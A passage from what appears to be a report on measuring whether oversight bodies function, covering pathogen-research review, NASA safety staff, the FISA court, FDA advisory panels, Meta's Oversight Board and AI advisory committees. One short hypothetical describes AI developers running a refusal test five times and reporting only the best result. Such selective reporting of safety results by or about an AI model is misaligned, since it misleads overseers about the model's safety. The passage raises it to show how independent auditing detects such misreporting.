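The department was slow to act on GAO's findings. By December 2025, it had still not defined "reasonably anticipated" or published more about the committee, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). HHS counted its projects on higher-risk pathogens but reported the numbers only within the government, so outsiders could not use them as a denominator.

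Meanwhile, the Biden administration issued a new policy in May 2024, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts. A year later President Trump ordered another, and in June 2025 NIH suspended funding for the research in question until that policy was ready. The resulting policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July.

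This policy bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might fall under the ban goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which recommends whether to fund it. The policy meets much of the checklist on paper. The body must have a charter, name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations.

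The larger change is to how cases are referred. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal might be covered, and an official at their institution must certify the application. Funding agencies must look for cases that both have missed. The test is now whether people with relevant expertise would generally expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", rather than whether one is "reasonably anticipated". This is a much lower threshold than "more likely than not". The review body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which scientists answered no.

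The audit could matter more than the rest, because it lets the body check cases that the filter screened out. Suppose scientists wrongly answer no for ten proposals in a year, and the auditors recognise every error they see. If they check a quarter of the statements, the chance that they find at least one error is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 percent. If they check 2 percent, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The policy sets a maximum but no minimum, so the body could audit nothing and still comply.

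Some of the old vagueness may also return. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared the wording would complicate matters. For instance, research counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and people can disagree about what is significant.

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will run it and has promised details later, but ASPR's page lists no members and no reviews. Silence in the first months would be very weak evidence about whether such a body works, because the funding suspension stays in force until the body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, and hardly any cases can reach it before then.

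### NASA's silent safety staff

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated and titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had noticed that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the evening before the launch, when the booster rockets' manufacturer at first advised against flying in the cold. The team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

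The chapter listed causes that an outsider with NASA's staff lists and organisation charts could have found before the accident. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had cut its safety and quality staff while the number of flights rose. The chief engineer at headquarters had twenty staff to cover safety, reliability and quality. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety. At Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

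Other signs were visible only from inside. The reporting rules did not get critical problems to the right level of management, and hardly anyone analysed the trend in damage to the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, one of which failed on Challenger. Marshall had formally barred launches because of the seal problem, then waived the bar for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved the launch told the commission they had known about neither the bar nor the waivers. By the checklist's terms, there were too few staff, they depended on the people they oversaw, and the referral route above them did not work.

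Seventeen years later, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found several of these faults again. NASA had created a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger. The Columbia board concluded that the office had not met the Rogers Commission's intent, because safety staff across the agency still got their funding from the programmes they checked. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses.

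Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the 2003 meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the foam that had struck Columbia's wing. But the board found that they accepted the analysis without challenging it. An investigator who checked only attendance would have found a problem in 1986 but not in 2003.

Both inquiries began with a disaster and worked backwards, which makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are. Plenty of organisations have small safety staffs and awkward reporting lines and never have a disaster. The signs are good reasons to suspect that a safety body lacks what it needs to do its job, but they don't show how likely an accident is.

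### Counting meetings and members

For most US federal advisory committees, an outsider can do several parts of this check in an afternoon. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies to announce meetings in advance, and each charter must estimate how often the committee will meet and what it will cost. The General Services Administration keeps a public database of charters, members, meetings, costs and reports. The act does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials, so if the pathogen committee consisted of HHS officials, as its chair told GAO, an investigator would have found nothing about it in the database.

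The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, used this kind of record in *Abandoning Science Advice* (2018). It looked at 73 science advisory committees and found that they had met less often in 2017 than in any year since 1997, when the records began. Nearly two thirds of the committees it could assess had met less often than their charters called for, and total membership had fallen by 14 percent in a year.

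The comparison with the charters is the most useful of these because it relies on a figure the agency chose itself, rather than the investigator's opinion about how often a committee should meet. But 2017 was a new administration's first year, when appointments often run late, so some of the fall may have been temporary. Meeting counts also don't show whether anyone used the advice, which takes a separate check.

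Auditors have found problems in the records too. GAO reported in 2004 that some agencies had appointed experts as "representatives" of an outside interest, which exempted them from the conflict-of-interest review required of members who serve as individual experts. A committee with a full member list can therefore still lack independence. In 2020 GAO called for more accurate cost data in the public database, so an investigator should check a committee's reported budget against a second source.

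### Two American AI committees

The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The board had 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the chip maker Nvidia. It first met in May and planned to meet every quarter. In November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others.

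In January 2025, the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the AI board, which had existed for about nine months. The department also dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. For the period since then, the check stops at its second line, because a board without members cannot be neglectful or captured. Before that, the AI board produced one substantial document, which is reasonable for nine months. Capture would have been a more natural worry than neglect, because so many members ran companies that the framework addressed, but one voluntary framework is not enough to reveal a pattern.

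The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer basis, because Congress created it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI policy. The Commerce Department named the first members in April 2022, and they met the following month. The committee published its first annual report in May 2023, followed by a series of shorter findings and recommendations, some on police use of AI. Judged by its meetings and reports, the committee was active in those years.

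That record does not show whether the committee is still active. A committee can legally exist while all its seats are empty, and a webpage of old reports looks much the same whether or not anyone still serves. To check the committee's status on a given day, an investigator needs the date of its latest charter, a list of members whose terms have not expired, and notice of a meeting within the past year. If the charter is current but the seats are empty, whoever should have filled them is at fault.

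Neither committee had a referral route, because neither was set up to judge particular AI systems. Nobody had to send them a model before releasing it, and they could not have delayed a release. Counting their refusals would therefore be pointless, and even a perfect record of meetings would not show that anyone in government was checking the models.

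## Looking for changes made before the formal decision

A body that judges cases can still go for years without refusing one. It may approve whatever arrives, or it may deal with weak cases before they reach a formal decision. Suppose developers bring 100 proposals to a committee and ten are weak. A careful committee warns the ten developers, and five withdraw while five narrow their plans. It then votes on the remaining 95 proposals and approves them all. A committee that reads nothing approves all 100, so both committees have a refusal rate of zero.

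To tell the two committees apart, an investigator has to look at what happened between the first draft and the vote.

| Trace | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts returned | Proposals the body sent back before deciding | Staff may return drafts over trivial points, and applicants may pad a first draft so that they have something to give up |
| Conditions added | Approvals with a limit, safeguard or reporting duty that the applicant had not offered | A condition that nobody enforces costs the applicant little |
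| Withdrawals | Proposals that applicants dropped after the body expressed doubt | Applicants also drop proposals for lack of money or interest |
| Questions asked | Questions about a particular case, and how many of the answers changed something | A standard questionnaire produces many questions and little scrutiny |
| Days of delay | Extra days that the body's objections added | A backlog also causes delay |

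If the oversight body deters applicants from submitting weak proposals, its records will contain none of these traces, so an investigator would have to look for evidence of deterrence in the applicants' files.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a useful test of these counts because officials have published both its refusals and its interventions before formal decisions, and investigators later checked some of the applications it had approved.

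### A court that almost never refuses

The court set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of spying or terrorism. Only the government appears before it. In 2002 the government made 1,228 applications, according to the Department of Justice (2003). The court approved 1,226 and modified the other two, and the government appealed the modifications. A decade later the approval rate was still above 99 percent, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

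The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered senators' questions in two letters. Walton (2013) wrote that the government usually submits a nearly final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The court's lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

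The approval rate covered only final applications. If the government dropped a draft because a judge was going to refuse it, the draft counted neither as a refusal nor toward the total.

Walton also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases refused even fewer wiretaps, five of 13,593 requests between 2008 and 2012. That suggests a low refusal rate is normal where government lawyers prepare the requests and can learn of a judge's doubts in advance, but it doesn't show that either group of judges is careful. Defendants can sometimes challenge an ordinary wiretap in court afterwards, but targets of FISA surveillance generally haven't been able to, so the surveillance court's mistakes are less likely to be discovered.

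Walton reported in his second letter that, for 24.4 percent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in the information the government provided or the powers it received. This excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the three months were typical, but warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could require judgement. The court was making those judgements about its own work while answering critics, so the figure may be somewhat high.

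Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by CIO, a technology magazine, called the data "practically useless" without more detail about what the court was objecting to. Walton had written that the court's lawyers sometimes met the government's two or three times a week, and KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, noted that critics could accuse the two sides of working too closely together. But the lawyers would also meet often if the court were getting applications changed. To tell which was happening, an outsider would need to know what the court's lawyers asked for and what they got.

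In remarks reported in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, James Boasberg, who also served on the court, later said that it required the government to modify about 20 percent of applications. He said judges might ask, for example, how the government knew that the target, and not his wife, would use a particular computer. A question like that could keep an innocent person from being wiretapped, so at least some of the changes were probably more than cosmetic.

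### How the counting rule changes the result

A 2015 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly counts that include the court's response to drafts. In its report for 2024, the office counts an order as modified if, for example, the court shortened the surveillance, added a reporting duty or changed the description of the target. If the government drops a draft after learning that the court would not approve it, the office counts that as a denial.

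The Justice Department counts only final applications, while the administrative office counts proposed ones, and their results for 2025 were very different. The Justice Department reported that the court approved 250 applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight, or about 3 percent. The administrative office counted 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The court granted 157 of those as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39 percent. The administrative office's count also includes applications for searches alone, but the two totals are only seven apart, so this cannot explain much of the gap.

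In 2024, the court decided 307 applications of the same kinds and modified or partly denied 79 of them, or 26 percent. The rise to 39 percent may mean that the judges became stricter or that the applications got worse, and we can't tell which from the counts. The counts also don't continue Walton's series, because Walton included changes to the government's information, such as extra facts about a target, while the yearly reports count only changes to the proposed orders.

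Outsiders occasionally see a refusal itself. In July 2025, the office of the US director of national intelligence released a ruling from that January in which the court refused to allow the use of a surveillance technique because it did not meet the law's requirements (ODNI, 2025).

The court's high approval rate is unlikely to be the result of neglect, because judges who ignored the drafts would hardly have changed a quarter of them. But these counts don't show whether the facts in the drafts were correct.

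### What the court's questions missed

In October 2016 the FBI asked a court for permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a private firm had hired to investigate Trump's ties to Russia. The court approved the application and three renewals, each before a different judge, which allowed about eleven months of surveillance.

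*Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI’s Crossfire* (2019), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what happened. Government lawyers filed the draft on 20 October, and the court's legal adviser raised four points the same day. Two were about Steele, and in response the lawyers clarified a sentence about his other reports and added details of his past employment to explain how he had a network of sources. The other two were about accounts or other facilities that Page was thought to use. The lawyers corrected an error about the evidence for an email account, and the FBI removed another item because its information was rather old.

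An investigator counting questions and changes would have given the court the highest rating. The timing looks worse, because the government filed the final version on 21 October, one day after the draft instead of the usual seven.

The application the court approved contained seven significant errors or omissions. For instance, the FBI left out that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and the FBI cited those dealings as grounds for suspicion. The application also described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", but most of it was uncorroborated and, according to the FBI agent who dealt with him, none had been used in a criminal proceeding.

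So the court's adviser had asked about the right person but had not learned what mattered. The renewals repeated all seven errors and added ten more. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency to say that Page was "not a source", and the agent who swore to the application relied on the altered email.

The inspector general found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, but did not get satisfactory explanations from them for the errors. Senior Justice Department officials had given the first application more scrutiny than usual and had missed the same errors, because the FBI had not given them the omitted facts. Having more people read the same draft would probably not have helped.

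### Checking applications against their sources

The FBI already had a procedure meant to prevent such errors, introduced in 2001 after the court had raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. For each application, an agent had to compile a "Woods file" with documents supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor had to check it.

In the Page case, the supervisor relied on the agent to highlight the relevant passages and did not necessarily read the rest of each document. The application stated that Steele had shared his election research only with the FBI and his client, but the document in the file that was supposed to support this claim showed that he had also given it to the State Department. Someone who read the whole document with the claim in mind could have caught the contradiction.

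Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, then had his staff examine other applications to see whether the Page case was an exception. They visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of the 29. His staff found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

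The staff chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so these rates may not hold for all applications. They also looked only at the Woods files, so some of the facts they questioned may have had support elsewhere. But they did not look for facts that the FBI had left out, which were the main problem in the Page case.

The Justice Department and the FBI then reviewed the 29 applications themselves and told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The department considered only four of these errors material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision, and concluded that none had undermined the legal basis for the surveillance. In another 209 instances, the Woods file lacked adequate support but the FBI later found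 it elsewhere.

The department's reply is partly convincing, since 38 of the 205 errors it judged immaterial were typographical and 42 were wrong dates. But others look more serious. One application stated that the target had returned from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence, but the file named a country on a different continent. The department was also judging its own applications, and even by its count three of the 29 had a material error. The inspector general did not judge whether the errors were material, but criticised public statements by the FBI and the department that seemed to tolerate error.

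The Page case and the 29 applications both suggest that the court's revisions are good evidence that it reads the material it receives, but not that the material is true. The court can therefore be diligent and still be "starved of information" in the sense used for quiet bodies.

Catching the errors required two checks of each application against its sources. Looking for a document to support every statement in the application would have exposed the false claims about Steele. Searching the FBI's case files for important facts missing from the application could have turned up Page's work with the other agency.

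Who does the checking and what happens to the results also matter. The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed a few approved applications every year, but they told field offices in advance which ones they would check. Even so, the reviews Horowitz examined had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. FBI headquarters had not used the results to work out whether the Woods procedure was failing. The department has since dropped the advance notice, and in May 2020 it began checking a sample of applications for missing facts.

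### Asking for the same counts at AI companies and institutes

A company safety board could publish similar counts for AI models. An outsider should ask how many tests developers reran because of the board's questions in the past year, how many safeguards they added or strengthened between the draft and the approval, and how many launch dates moved and by how many days. The two delays OpenAI's committee requested would belong in the last count. For an AI safety institute, an outsider should ask what a company changed after receiving its test results from the institute.

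The answers need a denominator and clear definitions. If a company abandons a release after learning that the board would not approve it, that should count as a refusal, as in the courts' yearly report. A short description of each kind of change would help answer Vladeck's objection, because a new block on questions about pathogens matters more than a reworded warning. The board should count a delay only if it has a dated record of its objection. Totals of this kind are published every year even for a court that deals with secret wiretaps.

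The outsider should also ask whether anyone independent of the developers compared the safety report with the original test records. Suppose the developers report that a model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests. Checking that figure against that run's records would catch an arithmetic mistake. But if the developers ran the test five times and reported only the best result, a checker would need the records of every run to find out.

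## Tracing what happens to the body's advice

When an oversight body can only advise, its effect depends on what other people do with the advice. The usual measure is the share of recommendations the recipient accepted, but a body can have a high acceptance rate without changing anything.

It is better to follow each recommendation separately and ask four questions. What exactly did the body ask for, and by when? Who replied, and could that person make the change? Did anyone then act differently? Would they have done so without the advice?

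The hardest question is usually whether the advice caused the change. An investigator can check whether plans or budgets from before the advice already included the change, and whether laws or lawsuits demanded it. They can also look at what a similar organisation did without receiving the advice.

An oversight body whose advice is always accepted may be influential or timid. Suppose one committee wants ten changes but asks only for the four that the ministry already favours, and gets them all. Its acceptance rate is 100 percent, but it may have achieved nothing. Another committee asks for ten changes and gets five, a rate of only 50 percent, but those five include three that the ministry had resisted.

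"Accepted" can also mean anything from a finished change to a promise to think about it.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It can refer a difficult application to a committee of outside experts. The committee usually votes in public, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 percent of them. Of these cases, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 and more lenient in 21. Of the 62 stricter decisions, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved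 29 of those, so many of the disagreements only delayed approval.

The FDA followed its advisory committees' advice about four times in five overall, but it departed from 13 of their 27 votes on safety measures for products, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had not taken the recommended measure within a year.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They checked the results for new drugs at two dates:

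| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's action one year later | FDA's action by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. After a year, a negative vote looks about as influential as a positive one. Over a longer period it looks weaker, because the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. These approvals typically took nearly two years, and new trial results may have justified some of them. But the FDA seldom took the new evidence back to the committee. When the committee did vote again on a drug it had voted against, it voted in favour all six times.

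The choice of date matters for safety votes too. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 such votes by November 2022, a much higher share than Zhang and colleagues found. The two studies cover different years and products, but some of the gap probably comes from advice that the FDA followed late. An investigator should therefore set a deadline for following advice before looking at the results. For an AI model, the deadline may have to be short, because a safeguard added after two years may protect nobody if the company has already replaced the model.

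Simple counts can also misrepresent what the advisers wanted. They voted to delay the cancer drug selinexor until a trial had finished, but the FDA approved it before the results came in. They also voted to defer a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, and the FDA waited for the trial before approving it. By the end of 2022, both looked like approvals against a committee's advice, although the FDA had done roughly what the committee asked with pembrolizumab.

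### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the committee in a way that favours the answer it wants. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers more often when the committee was divided. That fits persuasion, since a united committee is more convincing, but it also fits prediction, since a united committee may have had an easy case.

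An investigator could separate these explanations by recording which way the FDA's staff leaned before each vote, since the staff present their own analysis at the meetings. Suppose that in 80 of 100 cases the staff already agree with the committee, and the FDA acts accordingly. Suppose also that in the other 20, the agency follows the committee eight times. The agreement rate is 88 percent, but the votes probably changed no more than about eight decisions.

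A recent example of the problem involves a cell therapy that the company Capricor wants to sell for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting illness. An FDA official scheduled a committee meeting about the therapy in 2025, but a senior colleague cancelled it, and the FDA rejected the therapy that July (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). A year later the FDA consulted a panel, which concluded that Capricor had not proved the therapy's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected the therapy again in November 2026.

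It is hard to argue that the panel's vote caused the FDA's second refusal, though a tally would count this as advice followed. The FDA had turned the therapy down once before asking anyone, and the second time it accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. The vote may have made the second refusal easier to defend.

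### How a committee goes quiet when nobody asks it

While agreement stayed high, the FDA consulted its committees less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cites a 2022 study of how many newly approved drugs the FDA had first sent to a committee. The share fell from 55 percent in 2010 and 59 percent in 2011 to 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021.

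A committee that reviews six drugs in a hundred can directly affect at most six of the hundred decisions, even if the FDA always follows its advice. The FDA chooses which drugs to refer, much as NIH chose which pathogen research to refer, so a count of the committee's output mostly measures how willing the FDA is to ask for advice.

For a drug that nobody has marketed before, the FDA must either consult a committee or summarize in writing why it didn't. Those summaries are a good place to look for an explanation of the decline, but they may not be very informative. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the 2022 study questioned whether the FDA had stable and transparent criteria for referral, because the agency's stated reasons were broad.

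The decline became steeper in 2025. Lawrence reported that the FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024, and that meetings about drugs fell by 72 percent. One FDA official told reporters that the committees were costly and slow, and that members "do not do their homework". Meetings take a lot of work, and a regulator with good staff may not need one for a routine drug. But the FDA had told at least three companies to prepare for a meeting and then decided against it, which suggests that some of its staff still wanted outside advice.

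The FDA also went against the advice more often in 2025, rejecting three of seven recommendations, compared with 16 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The change may be partly luck, because at the old rate there would still be about a 9 percent chance of three or more departures in seven.

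No FDA advisory committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when cancer experts met to discuss two from AstraZeneca. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* quoted a consultant who thought it too early to call this a return. More meetings followed that summer. Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* that a panel in June unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine the FDA had at first declined to review. In September the FDA (2026) began recruiting nationally to fill committee vacancies.

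The committees are therefore busier than they were at the start of the year, but different people may now be choosing their members. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to handle. In July, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, noted that the result suited the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A hand-picked panel would probably have voted by a wider margin. Still, if political appointees choose the advisers and then follow their advice, the agreement shows little about the advisers' influence.

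### What "implemented" means at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations about Meta's wider rules do not.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Oversight Board's members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. The Board can hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes it receives. Users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 alone, according to its annual report for that year. Any effect it has on ordinary users must therefore come mostly from its recommendations.

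By the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) stated that the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of them. The 80 percent therefore includes any recommendations that Meta only promised to look into.

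Neither count is independent, because Meta is assessing its own work and the Board has an interest in appearing effective. The Board also depends on Meta for funding, which Meta has promised through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

An outsider can check some of the grades, because the Board attaches a test to many of its recommendations and Meta publishes its progress on each. Of the 89 recommendations listed in its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and had stopped work on two. "Complete" often means only that Meta plans to do no more. Of the 14 completed recommendations about transparency and policy, Meta described 11 as implemented in part.

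Two of those 11 concern CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what spread on Facebook until Meta closed it. The Board wanted Meta to give former CrowdTangle users quick access to the replacement, the Meta Content Library. As proof, it asked for a list of those users and how long each had waited, with at least 75 percent waiting three weeks or less. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and reported a new application portal instead. The Board also wanted a survey in which at least 75 percent of researchers believed they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta's entry describes user feedback and a log of improvements, but no survey. Privacy may justify withholding names, but it doesn't explain why Meta gave no waiting times.

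Other changes might have happened without the Board. After reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, the Board asked Meta to publish figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta now counts this recommendation as complete because it publishes such figures for EU member states. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish reports of this kind, and the reports do not cover the rest of the world.

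Measured effects are rarer. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company now gives users more specific notices when it removes posts after a government report. Over one year, the share of cases in which it notified users rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. Meta's behaviour changed, but the Board may not deserve all the credit, because EU law also requires platforms to explain such restrictions to users.

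The Board's own measurement shows that Instagram posts containing a slogan against Iran's leader rose by 29 percent after it ruled on the slogan, according to the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Protesters may also have had more reason to use the slogan after the ruling. Comparing the increase with use of the same phrase on a platform the ruling did not cover would help separate the two causes.

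### The decision Meta did not bring to its Board

In January 2025, Meta overhauled its rules without consulting the Board, so the changes did not affect the Board's acceptance rate. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, and stopped scanning automatically for less severe violations.

The Board responded in April by criticising the overhaul and making 17 recommendations about it, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported. One concerned Community Notes, the system Meta was introducing in place of fact-checkers, in which users add context to misleading posts. It asked Meta to compare the notes with fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume, to report to the Board every six months, and to publish the results.

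By the end of the year, Meta classed this recommendation as "in progress" but was still assessing whether it was feasible. In its update, Meta praised the notes' growing speed but gave no comparison with fact-checkers. In November 2025, it asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. That was better than not asking, but Meta had already made the main decision.

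### A worked example

Suppose a committee advises a government department that uses AI to handle benefit claims. It makes ten recommendations, and the department announces that it has accepted eight. An investigator returns a year later.

| Recommendation | Reply | What the investigator finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test each update of the fraud model for errors by age group | Accepted | Testing began after the advice, and staff held back two faulty updates | Demonstrable effect |
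| 2. Let claimants ask a person to review an automated refusal | Accepted | A new law already required this | Would have happened anyway |
| 3. Publish a list of all AI systems in use | Accepted | No list, and no date for one | Not done |
| 4. Train caseworkers to question the model's scores | Accepted | Everyone took the course, but they overrule the model as rarely as before | Done, no visible change |
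| 5. Keep records of automated decisions for two years | Accepted | The department already kept them for five | Already in place |
| 6. Consider replacing the chatbot | Accepted | Nobody has started the study | Not done |
| 7. Stop the chatbot answering questions about disability benefits | Accepted | Managers had planned to expand this use, but ended it eleven days after the advice | Demonstrable effect |
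| 8. Put a senior official in charge of AI errors | Accepted | The official has no staff and has handled no cases | Done, no visible change |
| 9. Tell the committee about new systems before launch | Rejected | No change | Rejected |
| 10. Suspend the fraud model until an outside audit | Rejected | No change | Rejected |

The headline rate is 80 percent, but only the first and seventh recommendations have a demonstrable effect. For both, the investigator has evidence of what the department was doing or planning before the advice and what it did differently afterwards.

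Two is a minimum, because the training may have made caseworkers more careful in ways that the rate of overruling does not capture, and the new official may still get some staff. The investigator should check both again later but not count them in the meantime.

The recommendations also differ in importance. Holding back two faulty updates may have spared thousands of people a wrongful fraud investigation, while a published list would have helped mainly researchers and journalists. The ninth could matter more than several of the accepted ones, because without advance notice the committee can only advise on systems it happens to hear about. The two rejections suggest that the committee is willing to ask for things the department does not want to give.

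## Comparing the record with known incidents, and telling capture from neglect

Tracing advice works only for problems the body noticed. To find the ones it missed, an investigator has to start from the incidents and work back to what the body knew and did.

### Building an incident log

The first step is to list every known incident within the body's remit, including near misses, from sources the body doesn't control, such as court filings, regulators' reports, news stories and companies' technical documents. The list for OpenAI's committee would include the attack on Hugging Face. It helps to finish the list before opening the body's own files, which may cover only the incidents it chose to write about.

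For each incident, the investigator then notes when the first warning sign appeared, when someone reported it to the body, what the body asked and did, and how many days each step took. The dates should come from documents written at the time, because people often misremember the run-up to an incident.

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the body, and it had no right to ask | Starved body |
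| Nobody told the body, and it could have asked but had no routine for asking | Neglect, perhaps with managers holding back bad news |
| The body knew and asked nothing | Neglect or capture |
| The body asked and accepted a weak answer | Neglect, capture or lack of expertise |
| The body demanded a fix and nobody made one | Lack of power |
| The body demanded a fix and got it before anyone came to harm | Working body |

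Any oversight body will sometimes miss something, so one incident proves little. Because successes seldom make the news, an investigator who leaves out near misses will make the body look worse than it is.

### Allowing for hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events that could have ended in several ways. Those told that a particular ending had occurred rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

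An investigator can easily make this mistake with an incident log, because most of its entries record events that ended badly. The investigator should therefore also sample periods when nothing went wrong and look for the same warning signs there.

Suppose a company made 1,000 software releases, ten of which caused an incident. Engineers had objected in writing to eight of those ten, but also to 297 (30 percent) of the 990 harmless releases. An incident therefore followed only eight of 305 objections, about 2.6 percent, compared with two of the 695 releases nobody objected to, about 0.3 percent. The objections were informative, and a working board would have asked about them, but nobody could reasonably have expected it to stop all 305 releases.

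A colleague who doesn't know which releases went wrong can also grade the board's response to each objection. The investigator can check what other people did with the same information at the time. If some of them acted on it, the warning was probably visible without hindsight.

### What courts accept as signs of a sleeping board

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and judges there have had to decide what a board's neglect looks like in its records. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company.

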